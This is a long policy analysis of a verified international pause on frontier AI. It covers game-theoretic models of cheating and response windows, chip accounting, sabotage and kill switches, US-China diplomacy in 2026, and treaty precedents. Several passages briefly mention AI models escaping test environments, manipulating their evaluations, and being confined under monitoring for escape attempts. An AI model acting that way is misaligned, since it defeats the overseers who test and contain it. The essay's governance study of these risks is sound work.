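Several of the simplifications make cooperation look easier than it would be. Gan assumes that every finding is true and that everyone believes it. Gan also fixes the follower's time to respond to a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If that window shrinks as well, the date can come forward to month 12.4. Even with enough monitoring, the countries may race, because each does better by advancing if it expects the other to advance. Other omissions make cooperation look harder than it would be. The countries in the game make one decision, while real governments would deal with each other for years and could reward good behaviour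 by renewing the agreement.

Gan's cheat is also much stronger than Plan A's, because the follower secretly runs its whole development programme with all the chips it would have used in an open race. If the chip count worked and left a cheat with only 1.5 percent of its chips, all of them doing research, Gan's equations would give a catch-up time of about two and a half years instead of 12 months. This figure is inferred from his model rather than reported by him, and it assumes that half the follower's chips would normally do research, that no new chips reach the hidden project, and that the project learns from the leader as fast as a full-sized programme would. A good chip count may therefore lengthen the response window more than anything in the table above.

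### What halting chip production would do

Gan's proof that the window must keep shrinking relies on growing compute. This suggests that the window would stop shrinking if the number of chips stopped growing, though Gan doesn't model an end to chip production.

Solving his equation for the follower with no growth in compute gives a rough idea of the effect. If growth stopped on the first day of the pause, the catch-up time would stay at about 15 months. If growth stopped after one year, the catch-up time would be about 10 months, and after two years, about 6.6 months. That is slightly less than the 6.89 months the countries need, so a halt after two years would come too late to save the agreement in this example.

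This inference favours the hardwired pause, in which factories stop making chips that can train frontier models. The old chips would also wear out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought most would break after about five years of use, which would shrink a hidden project that couldn't replace them. But if permitted research made training three times as efficient every year, and a hidden project could use the results, the window could keep shrinking almost as fast as before.

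The same commenter proposed going further and dismantling the supply chain. Both countries would destroy many of their chips, along with the factories, the most advanced chip-printing machines and the equipment that makes those machines. The commenter expected that if the agreement then failed, rebuilding everything and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave plenty of time to negotiate another pause.

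One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage in a world with hundreds of millions, but it might power the largest AI project left in a world that has destroyed most of its chips. The commenter answered that a cheat that secretly built a smarter AI under Plan A could put it to work on the huge data centres and robot industries that the plan allows, and that the AI would have much less to use in a world without them. Both points are reasonable, and which risk is greater depends on how well inspectors can find the last few chips.

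### How to answer a violation

Once inspectors find a breakout, the other parties have several possible responses. The speeds in this table are rough judgements.

| Response | Effect on the hidden project | Speed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume development | It continues, but may no longer get ahead. | Weeks or months | A race with more chips than before the pause |
| Impose sanctions | It may run short of parts and money. | Years | The cheat finishes first. |
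| Switch off the cheat's declared data centres | It loses the chips it could have expanded into. | Days | Severe economic damage |
| Destroy data centres the cheat has built in a third country | It loses the chips it could have expanded into. | Days | Retaliation |
| Sabotage or attack the hidden site | It stops or suffers a delay, if the attacker knows where it is. | Days or weeks | War |

In Gan's game, a country can respond to a breakout only by resuming development. This response is simple and needs nobody's permission, but the threat is believable only if the country would rather race than wait. In the main example it would, because a race is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. Gan also tries the risks from his own simulation, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower go ahead than race, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout,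 because the follower knows that nothing will happen when inspectors find it.

Safety research during the pause eventually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the countries would cooperate only from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race has a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the first day, but a pause is worth less. The countries stop paying for monitoring almost at once, or after 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much. A threat to race is therefore a poor way to sustain a long pause, and it is weakest at the start for the people who fear AI most.

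A restarted race would also be faster than the one the pause interrupted. Kokotajlo warns that the countries might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when they stopped. Under Plan A, if the deal broke down, they would destroy the data centres built since it began, which would return everyone roughly to where they started. Each country would either hold a kill switch for its rival's new data centres or have them located where it could easily destroy them. In Kokotajlo's example of such locations, the United States builds in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds in Canada. Each country could then destroy the other's computers without bloodshed or an attack on the other's homeland, which he hopes would avoid a world war.

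A kill switch works however short the response window is, and it doesn't require the injured country to start a race it fears. It has no effect on chips that the cheating country never declared, but it limits what a successful hidden project could do next, because a country with a new and better AI would want millions of chips to run it on.

Kill switches would also be dangerous in normal times. By the 2030s in Plan A, most of the economy runs on these data centres, so a rival with the switch could threaten to ruin the country over an unrelated dispute. A hacker who gained control of the switch could do the same. Data centres in third countries are harder to destroy by accident, but a commenter in the announcement discussion doubted that markets would welcome a plan to put American data centres in Mongolia under the threat of Chinese bombing.

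Sanctions carry less risk of war than an attack on data centres, but they are slow. Iran held out against sanctions for years, while the response window in Gan's example starts at one year and keeps shrinking. They would work best against a hidden project that needed replacement chips from abroad, and if Plan A is right that such a project needs more than ten years, sanctions might have time to work. They are also useful as a first penalty for small violations, such as late declarations.

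### Sabotage and the risk of war

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a version of deterrence by sabotage, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI, its rivals respond with preventive sabotage, which might begin with covert cyberattacks and could end with military strikes on data centres. Supporters argue that the great powers already deter each other this way, without a treaty, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

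MAIM could be an alternative to a verified pause or a way to enforce one. As an alternative, it leaves each country to guess how far its rivals have got and decide when they have gone too far. A treaty would improve on this by defining the forbidden activity and showing everyone where the declared chips are. As enforcement, sabotage has an advantage over resuming development because it can set the cheat back without making the injured country build dangerous AI too. A cyberattack that delayed a hidden project would also give the other parties more time to respond.

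Sabotage is most effective against large, known data centres, and a cheat would use small, secret ones. Governments would have to find nearly all of these sites before attacking, because the cheat could move its work to any that survived. A failed cyberattack would also warn the cheat that somebody knew about the project.

The commenter who proposed dismantling the supply chain expected that countries serious enough to destroy their own chip machines would also bomb a hidden project, and that this threat would deter anyone from starting one. The threat is believable against a small state, but carrying it out against China or the United States means attacking a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, to prevent a danger that some of its officials may not believe in. Each side might doubt that the other would attack, and might therefore risk starting a secret project.

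Force is therefore a last resort, but it is hard to leave out. A country that had survived sanctions and lost its declared data centres could still finish its hidden project without fear of attack if it knew the other parties would never use force.

### When the alarm is false

All these responses assume the breakout is real. Gan's inspectors never make mistakes, but real inspectors would have to interpret missing chips, odd power readings and defectors' claims.

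The error rates in this example are invented. Suppose inspectors raise one false alarm every ten years on average. Even if both countries comply, there is a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm during a 36-month pause. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a breakout is under way, and that inspectors would discover it at the rate Gan's example requires, 0.0319 findings a month. If an alarm comes, the chance that a breakout is happening is only about 35 percent.

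If every alarm led straight to a race, a 26 percent chance of racing by mistake would cut the value of cooperation in Gan's example from 2.5 to about 2.1. Breakout would become more tempting by comparison, and the countries would fund less monitoring. They would need a response window of more than 13 months but would have only 12 at the start, so the agreement could never begin. This is a crude extension of the model, but it suggests that automatic retaliation could harm a pause as much as cheating.

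An attack prompted by a false alarm could start a war over a breakout that never happened. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance which evidence justifies which response, and by starting with steps they can reverse. If chips at a site were unaccounted for, inspectors might visit within days. If the accused country refused to admit them, the others could stop its deliveries of new chips, then switch off some of its data centres without destroying them. They would resume development or use force only after several independent sources had confirmed the breakout.

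However, each week spent confirming an alarm leaves one less week to respond. If confirming the alarm and carrying out the response took two months, the countries in Gan's example would cooperate for 10.9 months instead of 18.9.

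## Getting the United States, China and others to agree

Inspections and penalties work only on countries that have accepted them, and so far no country has. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious accidents, but neither had accepted a limit on what its developers may build.

### Who would have to join

The United States and China would have to join first because the leading developers are there. If either stayed out, the other would be pausing alone.

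The agreement would also need the countries that control the chip supply chain. Besides the Netherlands and Taiwan, these include South Korea, which supplies most of the high-speed memory in Nvidia's best chips, and Japan, which sells much of the specialised chipmaking equipment and materials. Inspectors couldn't count chips at the factory without these countries' help, and any of them could weaken a halt by supplying a country that hadn't joined it.

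Taiwan would be hard to include in a treaty because Beijing regards it as part of China and wouldn't sign beside it as an equal. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, after Beijing took over China's UN seat in 1971, but the agency's inspectors still check Taiwanese nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States. Negotiators could try something similar for Taiwan's chip factories.

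The agreement would eventually need to include every country that could host a large AI project. A developer trying to escape a halt would look for plentiful electricity and a willing government. The United Arab Emirates and other countries are already building very large data centres.

Members could pressure outsiders by refusing to sell them advanced chips or chipmaking machines and by stopping them from renting chips abroad. They could also reward countries that join, for instance with cheap access to the best existing models, help testing those models and a vote on when development restarts.

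Without such rewards, many governments would see little reason to join, because a halt would keep them behind the United States and China for as long as it lasted. According to The Tribune's commentary *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), India has consistently argued that AI governance must not become a way to freeze the gap in capability. India has joined an American-led technology initiative and stayed out of a Chinese-led AI organisation, but has also avoided committing to other countries' plans for AI rules.

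### What each country would gain and lose

A pause would keep the gap between the United States and China roughly where it is. That suits the United States if it expects to lose its lead, and China if it expects to fall further behind. If American officials are confident of winning and Chinese officials are confident of catching up, both will refuse. Fear of losing control of AI is a reason to stop regardless of who is ahead.

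Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks this fear is a sufficient basis for negotiation. The two governments are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military AI, but she argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that neither gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves or evade oversight.

Both governments at least talk as if they share the fear. According to China's account of their September meeting, reported in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from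 the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump is the most obvious American obstacle. He has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, although he also calls for watching it carefully. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead, which he considers the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, supports talking to Beijing but warns negotiators to avoid "at all costs" binding commitments and verifiable metrics, which are most of what a verified pause consists of.

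Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who wrote the National Institute for Public Policy's argument that China would cheat, also claim that Beijing strongly favours arms control on AI. China's past behaviour doesn't fit this claim very well. When America and China met in Geneva in 2024, China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its chip export controls, according to people familiar with the talks whom *MAD problem* cites. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says in the same article that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power. Some in China also suspect that requests for safety data are a ruse to get the country's technical secrets.

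A government that planned to sign an agreement and then cheat would presumably have been more eager to start negotiating. The Chinese government may like limits on the United States but dislike the inspections that would come with them, which would explain both its public statements and its conduct in Geneva.

Export controls would be very hard to trade away. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. If the United States lifted such controls to get China to sign, China would have more chips to cheat with, and in Gan's model more chips mean less time to respond.

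Washington could instead offer only chips under treaty monitoring, or inference-only chips. The offer would be worth less if China could make good chips of its own. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own supply. He also thought China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, Washington can use chips to bargain for some time.

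### Why rivals rarely accept inspection

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector has to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but what the inspector sees may also help a rival attack that country. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would expose too much, and then the countries cannot reach an agreement even if both want one.

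Arms inspections can be used for spying. In the 1990s, while United Nations inspectors were looking for banned weapons in Iraq, American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, including sites that belonged to those services. Saddam Hussein's government had complained for years that some of the inspectors were spies, which turned out to be partly true.

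AI inspections could expose even more. A register of data centres would also give an attacker a list of targets, and armies and intelligence agencies may use some of the same computers. An inspector who understands a new training method can also remember it and take it home, which a missile inspector can't do with a missile.

Gan's agreement game leaves out the harm from exposed secrets, but it can give a rough idea of the effect. If exposed secrets raised the cost of monitoring by a quarter, the countries would need a response window of 8.6 months instead of 6.9, and the agreement in his main example would last 12 months instead of 18.9. Designs that check a job without revealing it therefore help with diplomacy as well as with catching cheats.

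A complete shutdown reveals the least about a country's AI work, because inspectors can confirm it without examining any code. A secretive government might therefore find a total halt easier to accept than Plan A's slowdown, which would open its laboratories' research to the world. However, it would have to make the large sacrifice of losing the use of the data centres it shut down.

### Four precedents

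The best evidence that rivals can inspect each other's most sensitive weapons comes from the START treaties between Washington and Moscow. New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. Because the inspectors needed only the count, the host could keep most of its secrets.

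Like missiles, chips can be counted, so the arms control precedent supports chip accounting much more than checks on research. It is less encouraging about timing, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to inspect each other's missile bases until 1987. An unrelated dispute can also end inspections that worked. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

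The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how to bring in outsiders. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 created a fund to help them pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

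Some producers cheated on the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, and later traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions fell after China tightened enforcement. The scientists found the violation by measuring the air, without inspectors in China, but AI training leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. The protocol also had two big advantages over an AI pause. Industry was developing substitutes for the chemicals, and nobody expected that making refrigerants would lead to world dominance.

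The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is politically closer to an AI pause. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to pursue disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build any and accepted inspections in exchange for access to help with civilian nuclear power. This unequal bargain has done better than many people expected. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do.

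The nuclear treaty has had serious failures, though. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors learned its extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agreement would have to work better than the nuclear one, because the world has survived four nuclear powers beyond the original five, but a pause would fail if even one country built superintelligence during it.

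The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union helped write it, signed it in 1972, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but knew little about the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

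This precedent counts against relying on whistleblowers. If each of 20,000 employees had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking, the secret would almost certainly have come out. The state kept it for well over a decade by choosing its staff carefully, watching them and telling most of them very little. Of the four precedents, the convention also most resembles a ban on AI research, because the forbidden work takes place in small laboratories and looks much like permitted work.

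Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors wouldn't catch cheats but could expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. This time it was a democracy that faced Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that the Geneva talks of May 2024 were still the only formal AI dialogue between the US and Chinese governments two years later. Contact increased in September 2026, when Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, spent about eight hours in New York discussing trade and other matters, including a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. Trump then hosted Xi in Washington from 23 to 25 September.

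The summit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council promised it "in November 2026". The State Council called the technology AI, and the White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

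These commitments oblige the two governments to talk again and create the channel. The Tribune points out that in 1963 both superpowers knew what a nuclear incident looked like, while the United States and China have not defined an AI incident or agreed on what each would have to report. It is unclear whether anyone would have to tell China if an American model escaped its test environment.

It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control. News reports of the meeting describe no separate session of the dialogue. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or officials may have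 met without announcing it.

China says the presidents promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to VOA, none of the written statements released after the talks includes this agreement, so outsiders have only Bessent's word for its terms. The agreement also doesn't limit what AI developers can build.

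Neither the United States nor China has a settled institution that could run anything more ambitious. A June 2026 executive order began to build an American system for evaluating models. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes that system as voluntary, contested and incomplete. At least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake in AI safety, but none has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models.

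### Appeals from other governments and the companies

On 21 September, just before the summit, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and they want governments to report serious incidents to one another.

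They also ask United Nations members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. This request comes closest to a verified pause, because such an institution could run the inspections. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. Japan and South Korea had not signed either, and an agreement would need both because they help make chips.

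On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 group of large economies. He sets out four guardrails in the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents, independent experts can check their work, and bad actors cannot get the technology. He hopes the group will sign at a summit in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). None of the four guardrails limits how capable AI may become, though outside checks could later help to enforce such a limit.

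The companies' leaders have become more specific. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, common industry standards and cooperation between countries, including China. In a sequel on 30 November, he suggested that the American government should be able to block training runs or releases, and that companies should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

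The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports both proposals and notes that no new laws passed in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Amodei's wait would slow development without stopping it, and either proposal would need international checks before it could bind a Chinese company.

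David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, dismisses Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't. Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, welcomes the appeal but objects that an industry-run body shouldn't decide how much risk everyone else must accept. She thinks promoting international cooperation is the American government's job. These criticisms are better arguments against letting companies write the rules than against a pause, which would stop the largest companies first.

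More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools governments would need to slow AI development. They don't ask for a pause, and they disagree about what should follow. One signatory from Google says deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis.

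On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

| Text | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* | Nothing binding. Governments would still have to negotiate the institution and its thresholds. |
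| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet, because the G20 has not agreed on a text. |
| Amodei's two essays | Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to match it. |
| Altman and Brockman's memo | Nothing, unless other companies or governments adopt the limits. |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing. The signatories speak for themselves. |
| White House accord | The companies promise to police themselves, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. |

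The American public seems more willing to accept limits on AI than its government. In a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 percent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such limits, but the polling company Gallup found similar support that year, with 80 percent of Americans wanting rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Both polls came before the escapes of 2026. People might also answer differently if asked to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

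A few politicians already want more. Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this can't wait until 2027. Such a law would impose a unilateral pause, but it would give American negotiators something to offer.

### If there is no treaty

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the American government in 2024. They interviewed leading arms-control negotiators for *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. They conclude that the two countries won't sign a treaty on the present course. Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it.

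Ratifying a treaty in the United States takes two thirds of the senators who vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests, with 48 votes in favour, even though the United States had already stopped testing. A treaty that let Chinese officials into American data centres could well get even fewer votes.

A president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote by making an executive agreement instead of a treaty. Arms limits have sometimes lasted without the Senate's approval. The Senate never voted on SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting nuclear missiles and bombers, but Washington and Moscow broadly kept to its limits until 1986. But the next president can withdraw from an executive agreement, as Trump did from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. An executive agreement also might not give the president the power to make American companies pause, so Congress would probably still have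 to pass a law. That needs a simple majority in the House but often 60 votes in the Senate.

The Senate is only one obstacle. Chinese officials would also have to believe that America was complying. Wagman proposes a pact designed for countries that expect each other to cheat. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a fast-growing share of AI research done by AI itself or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. When the signs appeared, the countries would slow or stop specified kinds of development. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that countries are better off keeping the agreement.

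The two governments could sign her pact before they agree that AI is dangerous, since neither would have to stop until the signs appear. But the signs are harder to check than a count of chips. Companies themselves measure how much of their research is done by AI, and they have a strong reason to report a low number when a high one would force them to stop. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help inside American companies, but Beijing would also need evaluators it trusted there, and Washington would need evaluators it trusted inside Chinese companies.

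Others would start smaller. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the September talks to begin with each side explaining its worries about losing control of AI, and said not to expect a treaty. The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis expects a process of at least one to two years that doesn't end in a single arms-control treaty.

A staged agreement might start with reporting incidents, then move to comparing safety tests, then to declaring large data centres and counting chips, and only then to limits on training. Counting chips early would be worthwhile even if the later stages never came, because chips sold before the count begins are harder to trace afterwards. The danger is that governments stop at the easy stages. The R Street Institute would be content with those, and cites the Cold War hotline as a success because its purpose was communication rather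 than arms control. The first inspections of missile bases came 24 years after that hotline, and a similar delay would be too long if AI advances as fast as supporters of a pause fear.

The Harris brothers expect an agreement to follow a disaster. Jeremie Harris describes a scenario in which an AI incident cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million, after which Trump negotiates directly with Xi. There is some precedent in the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

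The smaller shocks of 2026 have so far led to a dialogue, a promised incident channel and many letters. A much bigger shock could also push the governments apart, particularly if each blamed the other for an attack. And an AI system able to do that much damage might be impossible to stop.

Even the 1963 treaty was only a partial success. It banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside, but left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted at least seven. Both went on testing underground for more than 25 years. After an AI disaster, frightened leaders could likewise ban only what their inspectors could already check, and Jeremie Harris says the technology to confirm that China had stopped doesn't exist yet.

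## How a pause ends

A verified pause counts as a survival outcome while it lasts, but after it ends, it counts only if what follows is safe. A pause that held for ten years and was followed by a reckless race would have postponed the danger without reducing it much.

| Ending | What brings it about | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed restart | The parties decide that development has become safe enough. | They are wrong. |
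| Scheduled expiry | The treaty's end date arrives and the parties don't extend it. | Nobody has learned to make AI safe by then. |
| Withdrawal or collapse | A party leaves, or cheats until the others give up. | A race starts with no rules. |
| Indefinite ban | The treaty sets no date or conditions for a restart. | Enforcement has to work forever. |

Past treaties offer little guidance on an agreed restart. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them listed conditions that would end the whole treaty once it had succeeded. Their clauses on ending mainly cover how long the treaty lasts and how one country can leave. START, for example, ran for 15 years and let either country withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests in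 jeopardy.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, shows how withdrawal can lead to a race. Any member could end the treaty from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. Its navy was already planning the battleship Yamato, nearly twice the permitted size, and began building it in 1937. Japan's rivals had two years' warning, but Japan could use the same period to prepare.

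Even an indefinite ban could legally end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all consent, and a fundamental change that nobody foresaw can sometimes justify leaving. Finke thinks one likely example of such a change is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

### What the parties would wait for

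The conditions for a restart depend on why the parties stopped. The examples below come from Finke, who doesn't consider any of them sufficient alone.

| Aim of the pause | Possible condition for restarting | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent loss of control | Researchers can prove that a capable model meets safety requirements, or fully explain its outputs. | Many developers treat proofs of this kind as out of reach. |
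| Prevent catastrophic misuse | Skilled testers cannot get a capable model to produce harmful output. | A test can miss weaknesses that the public later finds. |
| Limit economic and political upheaval | Each government submits a plan for job losses and for its conduct abroad. | A government can submit a plan and never carry it out. |
| End the race between developers | One international project takes over frontier development. | The project could become more powerful than some of its members. |

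Testing can miss an AI system's weaknesses. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none of them got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

Finke rates seven types of condition for ending a pause on how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties could verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have precedents. Only progress in safety research and society's readiness gets a high rating for accuracy. A fixed date is easy to verify but inaccurate, because it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Another option is to wait until AI stops causing serious incidents, but an opponent of restarting could stage one, and good behaviour by permitted models is weak evidence about stronger ones.

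The parties also have to decide who judges whether the pause can end. A council of experts would know the science, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being overruled. Finke therefore recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions for ending the pause and that the member states decide whether to accept them. If the member states haven't agreed after five years, they can extend the pause by two years or end it.

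This arrangement favours whoever wants to restart, because a government can block an extension by refusing to agree to it. Under the MIRI treaty, whose council decides by consensus, a government could instead block the restart. A disagreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore end a pause under the first arrangement but prolong it under the treaty, so negotiators would need to settle what happens by default before either side knew which outcome it would want.

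### How long each design would last

| Design | Planned length | What should happen in that time |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty | Possibly decades | Researchers learn how to align superintelligence, and governments put strong controls on misuse. |
| Plan A | Five years at expert level, from 2035 to 2040 | Confined AI systems help people solve alignment. |
| Hardwired pause | About ten years | Inference-only chips replace the chips that can train frontier models. |
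| Finke's proposal | Five years, or seven with an extension | A new organisation works out when a restart would be safe. |

MIRI proposes such a long pause because its researchers think nobody knows how to align superintelligence or how long it will take to learn. Finke reports that they would end the pause only after experts reached a consensus that alignment methods work. They also want a single internationally monitored project to carry out development after the pause.

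Plan A projects faster progress because AI would do much of the research. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes models as capable as the best human experts working in guarded data centres, while other AI systems and people watch for escape attempts. Researchers would first have to get honest work out of models that nobody fully trusts. Once people could trust the results, billions of copies could work on alignment. The post allows about ten years for this in one place, but elsewhere puts the end of the work around 2040, in line with the scenario's five-year schedule.

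Plan A's supporters don't want to wait much longer, partly because treaties break down, hidden projects make progress and training gets cheaper. The world also remains at risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that safe AI might prevent. *Executive summary*, an outside account of the plan, predicts that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades.

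The longer a pause has to last, the more likely it is to collapse first. If, for illustration, an agreement has an assumed 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 77 percent chance of lasting five years, a 60 percent chance of lasting ten and a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. A thirty-year pause would need an annual risk below 0.9 percent to be as likely to survive as the five-year one. This would be a strong argument for Plan A if five years were enough to solve alignment. If alignment takes thirty years, a pause that ends on schedule after five would still end before the problem is solved.

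Plan A's pause would also be harder to maintain than MIRI's if AI models were already dangerous when it began. Inspectors would then have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run those models, which Barnett thinks may be too difficult.

The length of the hardwired pause depends on hardware rather than on an estimate of how long alignment will take. Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips restricted to inference were one to four years away, and warned that people could adapt some existing inference chips for training with little effort.

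In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, supporters of a pause longer than 25 years suggested using the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. A Plan A author replied that a large rise across the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years, and that smarter people might race faster. He still considered the longer pause a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A.

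### Why development would restart faster

A pause on training doesn't necessarily stop factories from making chips. If the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months, as in Gan's calibration, it will be 2^(m/6) times as large after a pause of m months. Development would then restart at 2^(m/12) times its old speed, which is the square root of the growth in the stock.

In Gan's simulation, the leader's development takes 18 months. His equations also give the time needed to complete the same development after a pause, assuming that the pause begins at the start of those 18 months and that chips keep accumulating throughout the pause.

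| Length of pause | Chips compared with the start | Time needed after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| None | The same | 18 months |
| 1 year | 4 times | 11.2 months |
| 2 years | 16 times | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 64 times | 3.6 months |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 1.0 month |

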